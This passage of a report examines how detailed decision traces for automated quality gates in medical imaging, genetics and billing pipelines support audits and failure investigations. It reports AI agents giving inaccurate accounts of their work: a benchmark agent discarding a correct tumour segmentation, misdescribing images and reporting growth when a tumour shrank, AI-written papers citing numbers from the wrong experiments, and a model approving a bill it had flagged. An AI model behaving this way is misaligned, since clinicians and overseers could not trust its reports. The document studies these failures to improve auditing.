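| End-systolic volume | 118 mL | 20 to 250 mL | Pass |
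| Estimated Dice score | 0.91 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Difference between stroke volumes | 17.1% | At most 20% | Pass |
| Difference from ejection fraction on echocardiogram | No echocardiogram | At most 10 points | Not evaluable |

The hospital requires the last predicate only for patients who have had an echocardiogram, so it doesn't prevent acceptance here.

The trace shows that one comparison came close to its limit and that another could not be made, but not that the mask is wrong. Because it records the observed values, it remains useful if the hospital later changes the limit. Someone could list every accepted mask with a difference above 15%, for example, whereas a stored "pass" would be the same for 1% and for 19%. The version of the gate matters because it determines the formula, including which stroke volume is the denominator.

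Two fields, the override and the list of consumers, can change after the gate has decided. If a radiologist accepts a mask that the gate rejected, the trace should keep the rejection and add who overrode it, when and why. A research database might read the mask a year later, so each consumer has to add its own entry to the list when it reads the file.

### Accepted masks need as much detail as rejected ones

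Accepted artifacts need detailed records too, because they include every false accept. Programmers have a clearer reason to log rejections in detail, since someone will ask why a mask didn't arrive. The gate in an earlier example rejected 1,130 of 10,000 masks and accepted 8,870, of which 70 were wrong. Detailed records of the rejections alone would contain nothing about those 70.

Records of sound masks are useful too, because they show what is normal. A difference of 17.1% looks unremarkable next to a limit of 20%, but more suspicious if nine in ten accepted masks have a difference below 10%.

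A record can easily omit the policy version by accident. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes software that chooses among several possible actions for an AI agent, removes those that break a policy, and records the choice. In the published example, the policy version appears only in the message explaining why one option was rejected. If every option had complied, there would have been no such message, and the record apparently would not have included the policy version.

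### Gates that stop at the first failure

A gate can save time by stopping as soon as one predicate fails. Suppose a mask has an empty slice in the middle and a 25% difference between the stroke volumes. If the gate stops at the empty slice, it never compares the stroke volumes, and the trace should record that predicate as "not run". It should not record "not evaluable", because the inputs were available, or "pass", because the gate never compared them.

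Stopping early also distorts the statistics. If 100 masks have both faults, the gate will record 100 failures for whichever test comes first and none for the other. If the team then fills the empty slices automatically, it can't tell from the records how many of the repaired masks will fail the next test.

One example is AnFiSA, an open-source program for finding the few variants in a person's DNA that might cause disease. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) applied one of its rule sets to a public dataset of 5,628,753 variants, and the rules selected 55. The program tests each variant against the rules in a fixed order and selects or rejects it according to the first rule whose condition is true.

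The published trace follows one variant in a gene called OBSCN through a shortened list of 14 rules. The first 13 conditions, such as a poor-quality reading of the DNA or a variant that is common in the population, were false. The last rule selected the variant because it occurs together with a second one, so that both of the person's copies of the gene are affected. The main attraction of this design is that a reader can see exactly which rule selected the variant.

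For other variants the trace is much shorter. If a variant fails the quality check at the first step, only that result is known. The third and fourth rules immediately select variants found by certain specialised programs, and the check for common variants comes fifth, so a variant can reach the final list without the program ever checking how common it is. The trace also shows only whether each condition was true or false. With a limit of 1%, a variant carried on 0.9% of gene copies looks the same as one that has never been seen.

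Each rule in AnFiSA also carries labels for the kind of evidence it uses, such as population data or clinical reports. Before the rules run, a validator checks that each uses only permitted kinds of evidence. This check can catch badly designed rules but not wrong inputs. Bouzinier and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and invite others to test it empirically.

Running every check on every output adds computing time. The older method for estimating a Dice score without a reference took 11 minutes per scan, so running it on 1,130 masks that a faster check had already rejected would take about 207 hours. A hospital can reasonably skip the slower check on those masks, provided it records that it did so. It can still run the slower one on a random sample of the rejected masks to learn how often the two checks agree.

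### Reason codes and missing evidence

Some gates run all the checks and base the decision on the most serious finding. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to judge whether a doctor's bill is justified. Ordinary software finds the fee catalogue that was valid on the treatment date, then checks that each billed code exists, that the quantity is allowed and that no two codes exclude each other. A language model reads the notes and classifies each billed item by whether they support it, contradict it or lack a required detail.

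Every finding becomes an entry with one of nine reason codes. The final result follows from the entries in a fixed order of severity:

not supported > not evaluable > insufficient documentation > supported

In one test case, a doctor billed two short consultations in person and one by phone. The correct record lists two rule violations, because the quantity was too high and the codes excluded each other. A gate that stopped at the first violation would have recorded only one.

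The model must also back up each "supports" or "contradicts" finding with an exact quotation from the notes. If it supplies none, the software changes the finding to "decision basis incomplete", which makes the bill not evaluable unless another finding requires rejection. The record keeps both the original finding and the changed one.

Recording the model's original answer as well as the final result proved important when Hölter and colleagues tested four models that run on a hospital's own computers. The software changed 21 findings because the model had given no quotation, and in 19 of these the model had been right. In one case, the notes expressly stated that an examination had not taken place. Gemma 4 31B correctly reported a contradiction but gave no quotation, so the software changed the result from "not supported" to "not evaluable". If the record had held only the final result, a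 reader would probably have concluded that the model misread the notes.

Recording reasons did not make the decisions more accurate overall. Across four models and 36 invented cases, the system reached the correct result in 111 of 144 attempts, compared with 118 when the same models did the whole job in a single step. The system wrongly approved 6 bills, compared with 16 for the single-step method, but nearly all of that improvement came from MedGemma 27B, whose wrong approvals fell from 14 to 5. An AI model drafted the cases, two of the researchers edited them, and each model went through them only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

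A clearer benefit of having software compute the decision from the stored findings is that the decision can't contradict them. When one model did the whole job itself, it recorded that a billed code had no entry in the catalogue and then approved the bill anyway. A gate for heart masks should also use software to compute its decision from the stored findings.

The contract has two weaknesses as a model for a per-predicate trace. A single entry covers all the catalogue checks that a bill passed, so the records of approved bills are less detailed than those of rejected ones. The quotation check is also very weak, because any text that occurs in the notes satisfies it, even a single letter.

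### What "accepted" does not mean

A trace can list every test and still leave a reader unsure how far to trust the result. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that a record should let a reader explain a decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these four uses. This section paraphrases them and gives possible answers for the heart mask.

| Question | Answer for the accepted mask |
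|---|---|
| What is the claim, and whose is it? | Model 4.2 marked these voxels as the left ventricle |
| Why was it in doubt? | No expert had outlined this heart |
| What was the evidence? | The scan, four masks and their volumes |
| Who or what decided? | Gate 1.7 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The combining rule and the predicate results |
| What is the outcome, and where does it hold? | Accepted for calculating this patient's ejection fraction |
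| What does it not establish? | That an expert would draw the same outline |
| What must remain true? | The patient has no shunt or leaking valve |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored masks and gate 1.7 |
| Who handles a challenge? | The imaging quality team, which arranges an expert reading |

The trace in the example contains the evidence, the rule and the result, but not what remains unresolved after acceptance or how to contest the decision. This omission can cause harm because people tend to read "accepted" as "correct". A researcher who finds the mask in a database might use it to train another model, believing that a cardiologist had approved it.

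Most of these answers are the same for every mask, so the hospital can write them once for each version of the gate and cite that document in each trace. Brandes's definition allows this because it assumes that the reader also has the items the record cites. He also limits his proposal to decisions that were open to dispute, and considers an ordinary event log enough where an agreed rule settles the matter mechanically. Most of a gate's decisions are mechanical in this way. Choosing the limits and overriding the gate require judgement, so those decisions should have a full set of answers.

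Chernov similarly compared his records with an ordinary log from a program that accepts or rejects one request at a time. He posed six questions an auditor might ask and checked which ones could be answered from each type of record alone.

| Question | Brain API record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request accepted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option was chosen? | Yes | No |
| What were the other options? | Yes | No |
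| Why did each rejected option fail? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an option that met the rules? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

This is the developer's own test, with his own questions, and it covers ten decisions. Three of the four questions that the ordinary log couldn't answer are about a choice among options. A program that receives one request never makes such a choice, and neither does a gate that assesses a single heart mask, so the score of six against two would not apply to such a gate.

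The question about re-deriving the decision does apply here. Chernov re-derived the decision in all ten cases, but he repeated only the last step, picking the highest-ranked option among those recorded as having passed. The equivalent for the heart mask is to confirm that the stored results lead to "accepted". This would not reveal an error in the gate's calculation of the 17.1%, because an auditor needs the masks themselves to check that figure.

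### Links to the scan and to everything computed from the mask

The fields for inputs and consumers are part of the *lineage*, the recorded links from inputs to an artifact and from the artifact to everything computed from it. *TRACEs* (Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lineage from the execution context, which covers the software, settings and commands. Someone investigating a wrong ejection fraction needs both, because the error could come from the mask or from the program that used it.

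Many systems keep this information in a separate database, so it is easily lost when someone copies or archives the file. Anderson and colleagues instead store it inside each output file. A small program on the same computer as each step writes the record before the file moves on. In a test with a seven-step analysis of bacterial DNA spread over several computers, every output contained a complete record.

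A record inside the file makes it easy to trace a result back to its sources. It is less useful for tracing which programs later use the result, because a mask can't contain a list of programs that will copy it next year. To find all of those programs, the hospital needs a central index in which each program registers the files it has read.

Structured records are also much easier to search than file names. In *An Artifact-based Agent Framework for Adaptive and Reproducible Medical Image Processing*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave every output of an image-processing pipeline a type, a set of attributes and a note of its origin. They then asked a small language model 20 questions of each kind about three collections of scans. On questions about where a result came from, its accuracy was 100% with the records and 75% to 80% with only folder listings and file names. On questions that required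 filtering by properties such as slice thickness, its accuracy was 90% to 95% with the records and 10% to 20% without them.

The second comparison is lopsided because file names rarely contain the slice thickness. Most of the remaining errors arose because the original scan files had missing or damaged headers, which left attributes missing or wrong in the records. A trace can be wrong in the same way if the scan's header gives the wrong voxel size.

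### Complete records can still be false

Software can check whether a record has all its fields, but a record can pass this check and still be defective. Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented records, each with one defect. A standard check of the record's structure rejected all 51 copies in which a required field was missing. It accepted the other 113, including those in which a field was present but empty. His additional checks caught these, but he designed both the defects and the checks, so the result shows only that the checks work as intended.

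In another, more worrying example, he rewrote a truthful record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and the altered record passed every check. Only a comparison with a log written by someone else could have exposed the change. He also examined 25 real statements that online platforms issued to justify restricting a user's content. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. In one, a required field contained only the French word for "empty".

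A gate writes its records automatically, so careless entries are mainly a risk in the reasons people give for overrides. But programs can also write false records. If the code uses a limit of 20% while the trace copies 15% from an outdated settings file, every trace will show the wrong limit. The trace should take its values from the comparison the gate made.

People may also change records later. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. According to one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

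*Tamper evidence* makes such changes detectable. In a common method, each new record is stored with a hash, a short code like a checksum, that depends on the record and on the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone edits the record of 14 May, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, and also signs each entry, in a system that checks actions proposed by AI agents, such as sending a referral, before they take effect. On one workstation, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, and verifying a chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. These tests used stored patient data, not live care, but they suggest computing time is no obstacle.

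Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an administrator with enough access could delete the end of the chain, or replace both the records and the program that verifies them. They therefore recommend regularly publishing the latest hash to an outside witness, storing the records on media that can't be overwritten, and giving an oversight body its own read-only copy.

A hash chain also can't prove that a record was true when the gate wrote it, or that the gate wrote one at all. Comparing the number of outputs with the number of records is a simple defence against missing records. If the segmentation model produced 10,000 masks and the gate has records of 9,940, someone should look for the other 60.

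### Storage, privacy and records that nobody reads

A trace like the one for the heart mask takes up perhaps 2 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them need about 20 megabytes. At one byte per voxel, 10,000 masks of 256 × 256 × 12 voxels take up almost 8 gigabytes before compression. This is still much less than the scans take up, and the hospital keeps those anyway.

Storage becomes a problem when a pipeline makes many small decisions. If AnFiSA ran all 21 of its rules on each of the 5.6 million variants in one dataset, it would produce about 118 million results. In such cases it makes sense to store full traces for the selected variants and a random sample of the rejected ones, and only the deciding rule for the rest.

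Model development raises the same problem. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that gives each medical imaging model a verifiable identity and links it to its training data, processing steps and code. An investigator can then look up what an entry like "segmentation model 4.2" refers to. They recommend tracking only the final model, because storing the details of every training run would create too much overhead. The record would therefore show how the model was made, but not which alternatives its developers discarded.

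Protecting patients' privacy is harder than storing the records. A trace contains a patient's measurements, and a billing record of the kind Hölter and colleagues propose contains sentences from the notes, so the hospital has to protect both as carefully as the originals. In trial screening, full traces would also preserve health details of thousands of people who were never eligible and may not know that software screened them.

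If a hash chain contains the patient's data, deleting one record breaks the chain. Wu and colleagues put only hashes in the ledger and keep the full decision record separately, which should allow a hospital to delete the record and leave the chain intact. But a plain hash of a short entry such as a date of birth offers little protection, because anyone can hash all possible dates and compare. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

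Checking 10,000 masks a year against six predicates produces 60,000 results, and nobody will read them one by one. The records are useful only if people can query them, for example for all accepted masks within three percentage points of a limit. Fixed names and units for each field are therefore more valuable than written explanations. Automatically generated prose can be worse than none. Brandes found that the sample records supplied with his own format used identical text to describe how to challenge a decision in five unrelated areas, from label disputes to software approvals.

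### Does the law require this much detail?

Three sets of rules are especially relevant to these pipelines, and none of them explicitly requires the result of each predicate.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying what the record must contain. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale and let users monitor its operation. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties do not apply yet because an amending law has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

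A failed predicate is arguably an event that helps to identify a risk, but the Act is harder to read as requiring a record of the observed value of every predicate that passed. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 lists specific log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for medical software. Wu and colleagues write that their ledger meets the Act's logging requirement, but a much simpler log might meet it too.

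The six-month minimum may also be too short. A wrong ejection fraction can remain in a trial's data for years before anyone analyses them. A hospital that deletes its traces after six months would still have the result but not the evidence for it.

Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to an explanation. As Brandes notes, the explanation covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A trace would make this explanation easier for a hospital to write, but the article doesn't require a trace.

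The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, apply to records that other FDA rules require, including many in drug trials. Systems must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not hide earlier content, and the audit trail must be kept as long as the record. These rules would cover a radiologist's override well, but they focus on who changed a record and when, so a record that says only "accepted" and is never changed could satisfy them.

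The latest revision of good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials (ICH E6(R3), 2025), takes a similar approach. Under this standard, computer systems should preserve original data and document every later change, with the reason where appropriate. Sponsors should also make sure that the systems they use are fit for purpose, and put more effort into the data that matter most. A sponsor could cite this to justify demanding detailed traces for an automated eligibility check, but the guideline lets the people running the trial choose the level of detail.

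Public documents show little about what manufacturers record in practice. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined the FDA's public summaries for AI-enabled medical devices from 2021 to 2025. They found evidence of traceability in 43 of 519 summaries, or 8.3%. They had excluded another 586 that contained no relevant evidence on any of their six topics. Including those lowers the share to 3.9%.

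The definition of traceability was broad. A summary qualified if it described the origin of the data or model, quality control, continuous evaluation or a logging procedure. Most of the qualifying summaries referred to technical documentation, version control or test procedures, so the share with a record of each individual decision is probably even smaller. But Salih and colleagues assessed only the public summaries, and a device may keep detailed logs that its summary doesn't mention. A hospital that wants to know what a device logs has to ask the manufacturer, preferably before signing the contract.

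## How do such records help an investigation after a failure?

Suppose that four months after the gate accepted the heart mask with the missing slice, the patient has an echocardiogram. It shows an ejection fraction of 34%, and the cardiologist asks why the hospital's database has 41%. An inquiry could go through six steps:

1. Confirm that the database value is wrong.
2. Follow the lineage back to the masks.
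3. Read the trace of each mask.
4. Identify the cause.
5. Find the other patients whom the same cause may have affected.
6. Correct their results and review every decision that used them.

The first step needs care because ejection fractions from echocardiograms and magnetic resonance scans often differ by a few percentage points in the same patient. An expert therefore outlines the ventricle on the original scan and gets 35%. The lineage links the result to the ejection-fraction program and the two left ventricle masks, and the checksums confirm that these are the files the gate tested. The expert then opens the end-systolic mask and finds its last slice empty, although the scan shows the ventricle there. The team should copy the masks and records before anyone corrects the database, because a correction could overwrite them.

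### Finding where a number came from

Tracing a result to its source is hard if the record doesn't make clear what each number describes. A search for "41" in a hospital's files would find ages, blood results and other patients' ejection fractions.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied this problem in research papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. The agents' result files were all available. Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 papers, including 211 reported results. They traced 158 of the results to the right source. Of the other 53, six had no source in the files and 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In one paper, a reported error was the standard deviation from a different experiment. In another, the only match for a scientific result of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57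 seconds.

Checking whether a number appears somewhere in the files is nearly useless, because it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label under which a file stores it. The program certified 85 numbers, 78 of which the annotators had traced to the right source, but it recognised only about a third of all traceable numbers. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable, so an investigator's failure to link a result to its source doesn't show that the result is false.

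The way the agents recorded their results affected how easily the program could trace them. The program matched a reported entropy of 0.8749 to a file entry with "entropy" in its label, but a reported 0.1000 matched 24 entries, none of which clearly described the same quantity. Numbers that an agent calculated while writing and never saved were impossible to trace. The papers were in physics, chemistry and related fields, so the percentages don't apply to hospitals, but values in a database field called "result" would be hard to trace for the same reason.

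A hospital might use a language model for the tracing. When Claude Opus 5.5 received the same evidence as the annotators, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. A model would be useful for suggesting where to look, but a person should confirm the link.

### Five possible causes

A wrong result after an accepted mask can have five causes, and each leads to a different search for other patients.

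| Cause | What the trace shows | What to search next |
|---|---|---|
| No predicate covered the error | Every predicate passed | All accepted masks, using a new predicate |
| A limit was too loose | The relevant predicate passed, often close to its limit | Accepted masks between the old limit and a stricter one |
| A predicate was not evaluable | "Not evaluable", followed by acceptance | Accepted masks with the same status |
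| Someone overrode a rejection | A failed predicate and an override | Overrides by the same person or for the same reason |
| The consumer misused a sound mask | Every predicate passed | All results from that version of the consumer |

The first and last causes can look identical in the trace, so someone has to open the mask to tell them apart. If the mask is sound, the fault is probably in the consumer, which may, for example, have multiplied by slice thickness instead of slice spacing.

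No version of the gate could have made the comparison with an echocardiogram for the example patient, because there wasn't one yet. The 17.1% difference in stroke volume is more useful to investigators, because the hospital could have set the limit below 20%.

Investigators should be wary of blaming the first value they find near a limit. If each of six predicates independently comes close to its limit in 10% of sound masks, 47% of sound masks will have at least one such value (1 − 0.9⁶). Here, though, the missing slice explains the 12 mL difference exactly, which is strong evidence that the limit was at fault.

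Searching with a stricter limit would still find only some of the other faulty masks. With the variation assumed earlier for choosing a limit, 65 of every 100 masks with a missing slice pass a 20% limit, and 40 pass a 15% limit. A search for accepted masks between 15% and 20% would therefore find 25 of the 65 accepted faulty masks, along with about 5% of all sound masks.

### A correct segmentation that the agent threw away

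Misuse of a correct output file is easy to mistake for a segmentation error. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) gives an example from a test in which AI agents operate ordinary medical imaging software. The test system logs every action with its settings, the state of the image viewer and any files it produced.

In one case, an agent had to locate a lung tumour on a combined PET and CT scan and answer five questions about it. It got four wrong and placed the tumour in the lower right lung instead of the upper left. The log shows that the segmentation tool's first segmentation was centred less than 2 mm from the centre of the reference tumour. The agent discarded it, picked a point on the other side of the chest by hand, and had the tool segment whatever was there. The agent based its answer on this new segmentation, which lay more than 20 cm from the tumour. A reviewer who saw only the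 answers might conclude that the tool had failed to find the tumour, but replacing the tool would not have prevented this error.

The researchers knew which segmentation was right because they had a reference. A hospital wouldn't have one, but it could see from the log that two attempts to mark the same tumour were more than 20 cm apart, and a simple check could flag such gaps in future. The log doesn't show why the agent abandoned the first segmentation.

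Another case shows that a log should record what the software did as well as what the agent requested. To compare two brain scans from different dates, the agent asked the software to align one type of image, but the software applied the alignment for another type. The agent then described the "registered" images of the first type in its conclusion and judged the disease stable, although the tumour had responded completely. A log containing only the request would not have revealed the mismatch.

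In a third case, the agent reported that a brain tumour had grown by 119% when it had actually shrunk. The log shows that the agent had drawn the same box on the screen for both scans and had never measured the tumour's edges. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate particular failures, so the cases don't show how often logs lead to a clear explanation.

### Which step failed?

A pipeline with many steps also needs a record of where processing stopped. In *Automated CMR Quantification of Pulmonary Artery Size-Based and Slow-Flow Metrics*, Alghamdi, Hokmabadi and colleagues (2026) kept such a record for software that measures the pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lungs and widens when the pressure in it is too high. The software segments the artery and counts voxels to get its volume. Measuring the diameter requires further geometric steps, as it does for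 the aorta, and landmarks such as the point where the artery divides.

In 1,431 scans from one manufacturer's machines, the volume measurement failed 18 times (1.3%) and the diameter measurement 363 times (25.4%). The software therefore measured the volume but not the diameter in at least 345 scans. The log shows that it failed to find the far end of the left branch in 223 scans and the point where the artery divides in 95. These two steps account for 88% of the diameter failures, and both come after segmentation. Without the log, a developer might have spent months improving the segmentation model.

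The researchers also compared the failed scans with the successful ones. Voxel size, the amount of the vessel in view and breaks in the mask were broadly similar, so none of these readily explained the failures. They suspect the cause was the wide slice spacing, about 10 mm, which is normal in this kind of scan.

A log of this kind records steps that didn't finish, but it shows nothing unusual when a step finishes with a wrong answer. Alghamdi and colleagues found misplaced centrelines only by looking at them, and then counted those scans as failures too.

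Even the successful diameter measurements were about 4 mm smaller on average than those in the clinical reports. To find out why, the researchers measured the arteries of 40 patients by hand on two types of image. About 2 mm of the difference arose because the clinicians and the software had used different types of image, and about another 2 mm came from the way the software measured. No record of the software's steps could have explained the difference, because that required new measurements.

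### From one patient to 40,000 masks

A trace can also save investigators work once they know the cause of a failure. In another invented case, a hospital has accepted 40,000 heart masks, and one of them has produced a wrong ejection fraction. The trace shows that the model returned an empty mask for the right ventricle, so the gate recorded the comparison of stroke volumes as "not evaluable". The gate should then have sent the left-ventricle mask to a person, but a programming mistake caused it to accept the mask.

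A search of the traces finds 1,200 accepted masks with the same status, or 3% of the total. Experts inspect them and find 90 faulty. They correct the 90 masks, recalculate the ejection fractions and use the lineage to find every program that read the old values. For 12 patients, the wrong value had changed a decision about treatment or trial eligibility. The other 78 results also need correcting, since another program may use them later. Some corrections will come too late, for example if a trial has already closed.

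At two minutes per mask, checking the 1,200 takes 40 hours, and checking all 40,000 would take more than 1,300. But the fair baseline is a hospital that kept its masks and not its traces. That hospital could rerun the stroke-volume comparison on all 40,000 to find out which were not evaluable. At one second each, this would take about 11 hours of computing and hardly any human time. With a slow check, such as the older Dice estimate that took 11 minutes per scan, a rerun would take about 7,300 hours on one computer. A hospital that had kept neither would have to segment every scan again with the old model, if it still had it.

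The search finds only errors with the known cause. If 0.5% of the remaining 38,800 masks are wrong for other reasons, the search misses 194 faulty masks, more than twice as many as the inquiry found. An expert who checked 300 of the 38,800 at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors.

The search for other patients is harder if the gate stops at the first decisive rule, as the genetics program AnFiSA does. If one of its early rules were wrong, Bouzinier and colleagues could list every variant that rule had decided, but they would still have to run the later rules on those variants to learn the correct results.

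### When the error passed every predicate

Suppose instead that the model leaves the last slice out of the end-systolic masks of both ventricles, so that the errors cancel when the stroke volumes are compared and every predicate passes. The trace rules out an override or a predicate that couldn't be evaluated, and no sensible limit on the difference between stroke volumes would have caught the errors. The remaining explanations are an error that no predicate covered or misuse by the consumer, and an expert can tell which it is by opening the masks. The trace narrows the inquiry, but it doesn't identify the error or the other patients affected.

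To find them, the hospital needs a new predicate, such as one that flags any heart whose end-systolic mask has at least two fewer slices than its end-diastolic mask. (One fewer is common, because the heart shortens as it contracts.) The hospital then has to *replay* the gate, which means running it again on stored artifacts with the new predicate.

Whether this is possible depends on what the hospital kept.

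| What the hospital kept | Can it test a new limit? | Can it test a new predicate? |
|---|---|---|
| The word "accepted" | No | No |
| Traces | Yes | Only if the recorded values are enough |
| Traces and masks | Yes | Yes, unless it needs the scan |
| Traces, masks and scans | Yes | Yes |

The trace in the example records the number of slices in the scan but not the number that contain the ventricle, so investigators could not test the new predicate without the masks.

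Replay also shows how many sound masks a new predicate would have stopped, before the hospital adopts it. If the predicate flags 800 of the 40,000 masks and experts find that 60 are faulty, it would have stopped 740 sound ones. The hospital can then decide whether finding the 60 is worth the reviewing time. If the correction loosens a rule, replaying rejected masks under the new rule can show which patients the gate wrongly stopped.

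Investigators can also replay the old gate's rules, which should reproduce its recorded decisions and values exactly. If they don't, the hospital may have changed the software without changing its version number, or someone may have altered the masks or the traces.

Artifacts regenerated during an investigation may differ from those the pipeline produced for the patient. Regenerating artifacts instead of keeping them saves storage, and may work for a segmentation model that always gives the same output for the same scan, but it doesn't work for the agents in the imaging benchmark. When the benchmark's developers ran one agent ten times on the same pair of scans, it completed the expected alignment procedure only three times. In ten runs of a segmentation task, some masks covered large areas of healthy brain, others marked a small region that looked like tumour, and two runs produced no mask.

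### Do traces make inquiries better?

A direct test would give two groups of investigators the same known failures, provide traces to only one group, and compare how quickly and how often each found the right cause. None of the studies above did this. Alghamdi and colleagues and the benchmark's developers analysed their own logs without a comparison group, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured whether numbers could be traced, not how long an inquiry took. Brandes also notes that he has not tested whether people with a complete decision record can explain or challenge a decision better than people with a conventional one. The claim that traces save time therefore rests mainly on arithmetic like that for the 40,000 masks. That arithmetic is sound when a search isolates the cause, but nobody knows how often this happens in real inquiries.

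A detailed record may do harm if it makes people less suspicious. A list of six passed predicates looks more convincing than the word "accepted", but neither shows that the mask is right. An investigator who sees only passes might stop looking, or blame the consumer without opening the mask.

Brandes constructed an example of a truthful record that documents a wrong decision. In the example, a rule labels a change to a clinical trial's main outcome "material" if researchers made it after patients began to enrol. The record dates the change before the planned start of the study, yet the system labelled it "material". The record passes all four of his automatic checks because none of them applies the rule. It is still useful to someone who works through the decision again, because comparing the two dates reveals the mistake. However, it could mislead someone who sees only that it is complete.

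For a heart mask, software can do much of this work by recalculating a sample of the gate's decisions from the stored masks. This software should be separate from the gate's code, because rerunning that code would reproduce any errors in it.

### Would sampling or checking outcomes find more?

Critics of detailed traces have a good case that, before anyone has noticed a failure, the same effort would find more errors if experts reviewed a random sample of accepted masks. This review can reveal any kind of error an expert can see, including those that pass every predicate, without anyone having to guess the cause first.

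Checking outcomes can take even less work. Software could compare each ejection fraction with the value from any later echocardiogram and list the large differences. But a threshold of 10 percentage points would have missed the example patient, whose values of 41% and 34% differ by seven points. The cardiologist noticed because only the 34% value met the criterion for considering a defibrillator. Outcomes also arrive late, and many patients never have the second test.

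A correct outcome can also hide faulty evidence. In the imaging benchmark's lung cases, general-purpose AI models averaged 0.36 out of 1 for their answers. When credit also required the right location for the tumour, the average fell to 0.03. A hospital that checked only the answers would have counted as successes many cases in which the model hadn't located the tumour correctly. The models are from earlier in 2026, and newer ones may do better.

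Once someone has found a failure and its cause, the trace makes finding other faulty masks much more efficient. An expert can check 300 masks in ten hours, at two minutes each. In the invented hospital, where 284 of the 40,000 masks are faulty, 300 masks chosen at random would include about two faulty ones, while 300 from the list of 1,200 would include about 22.
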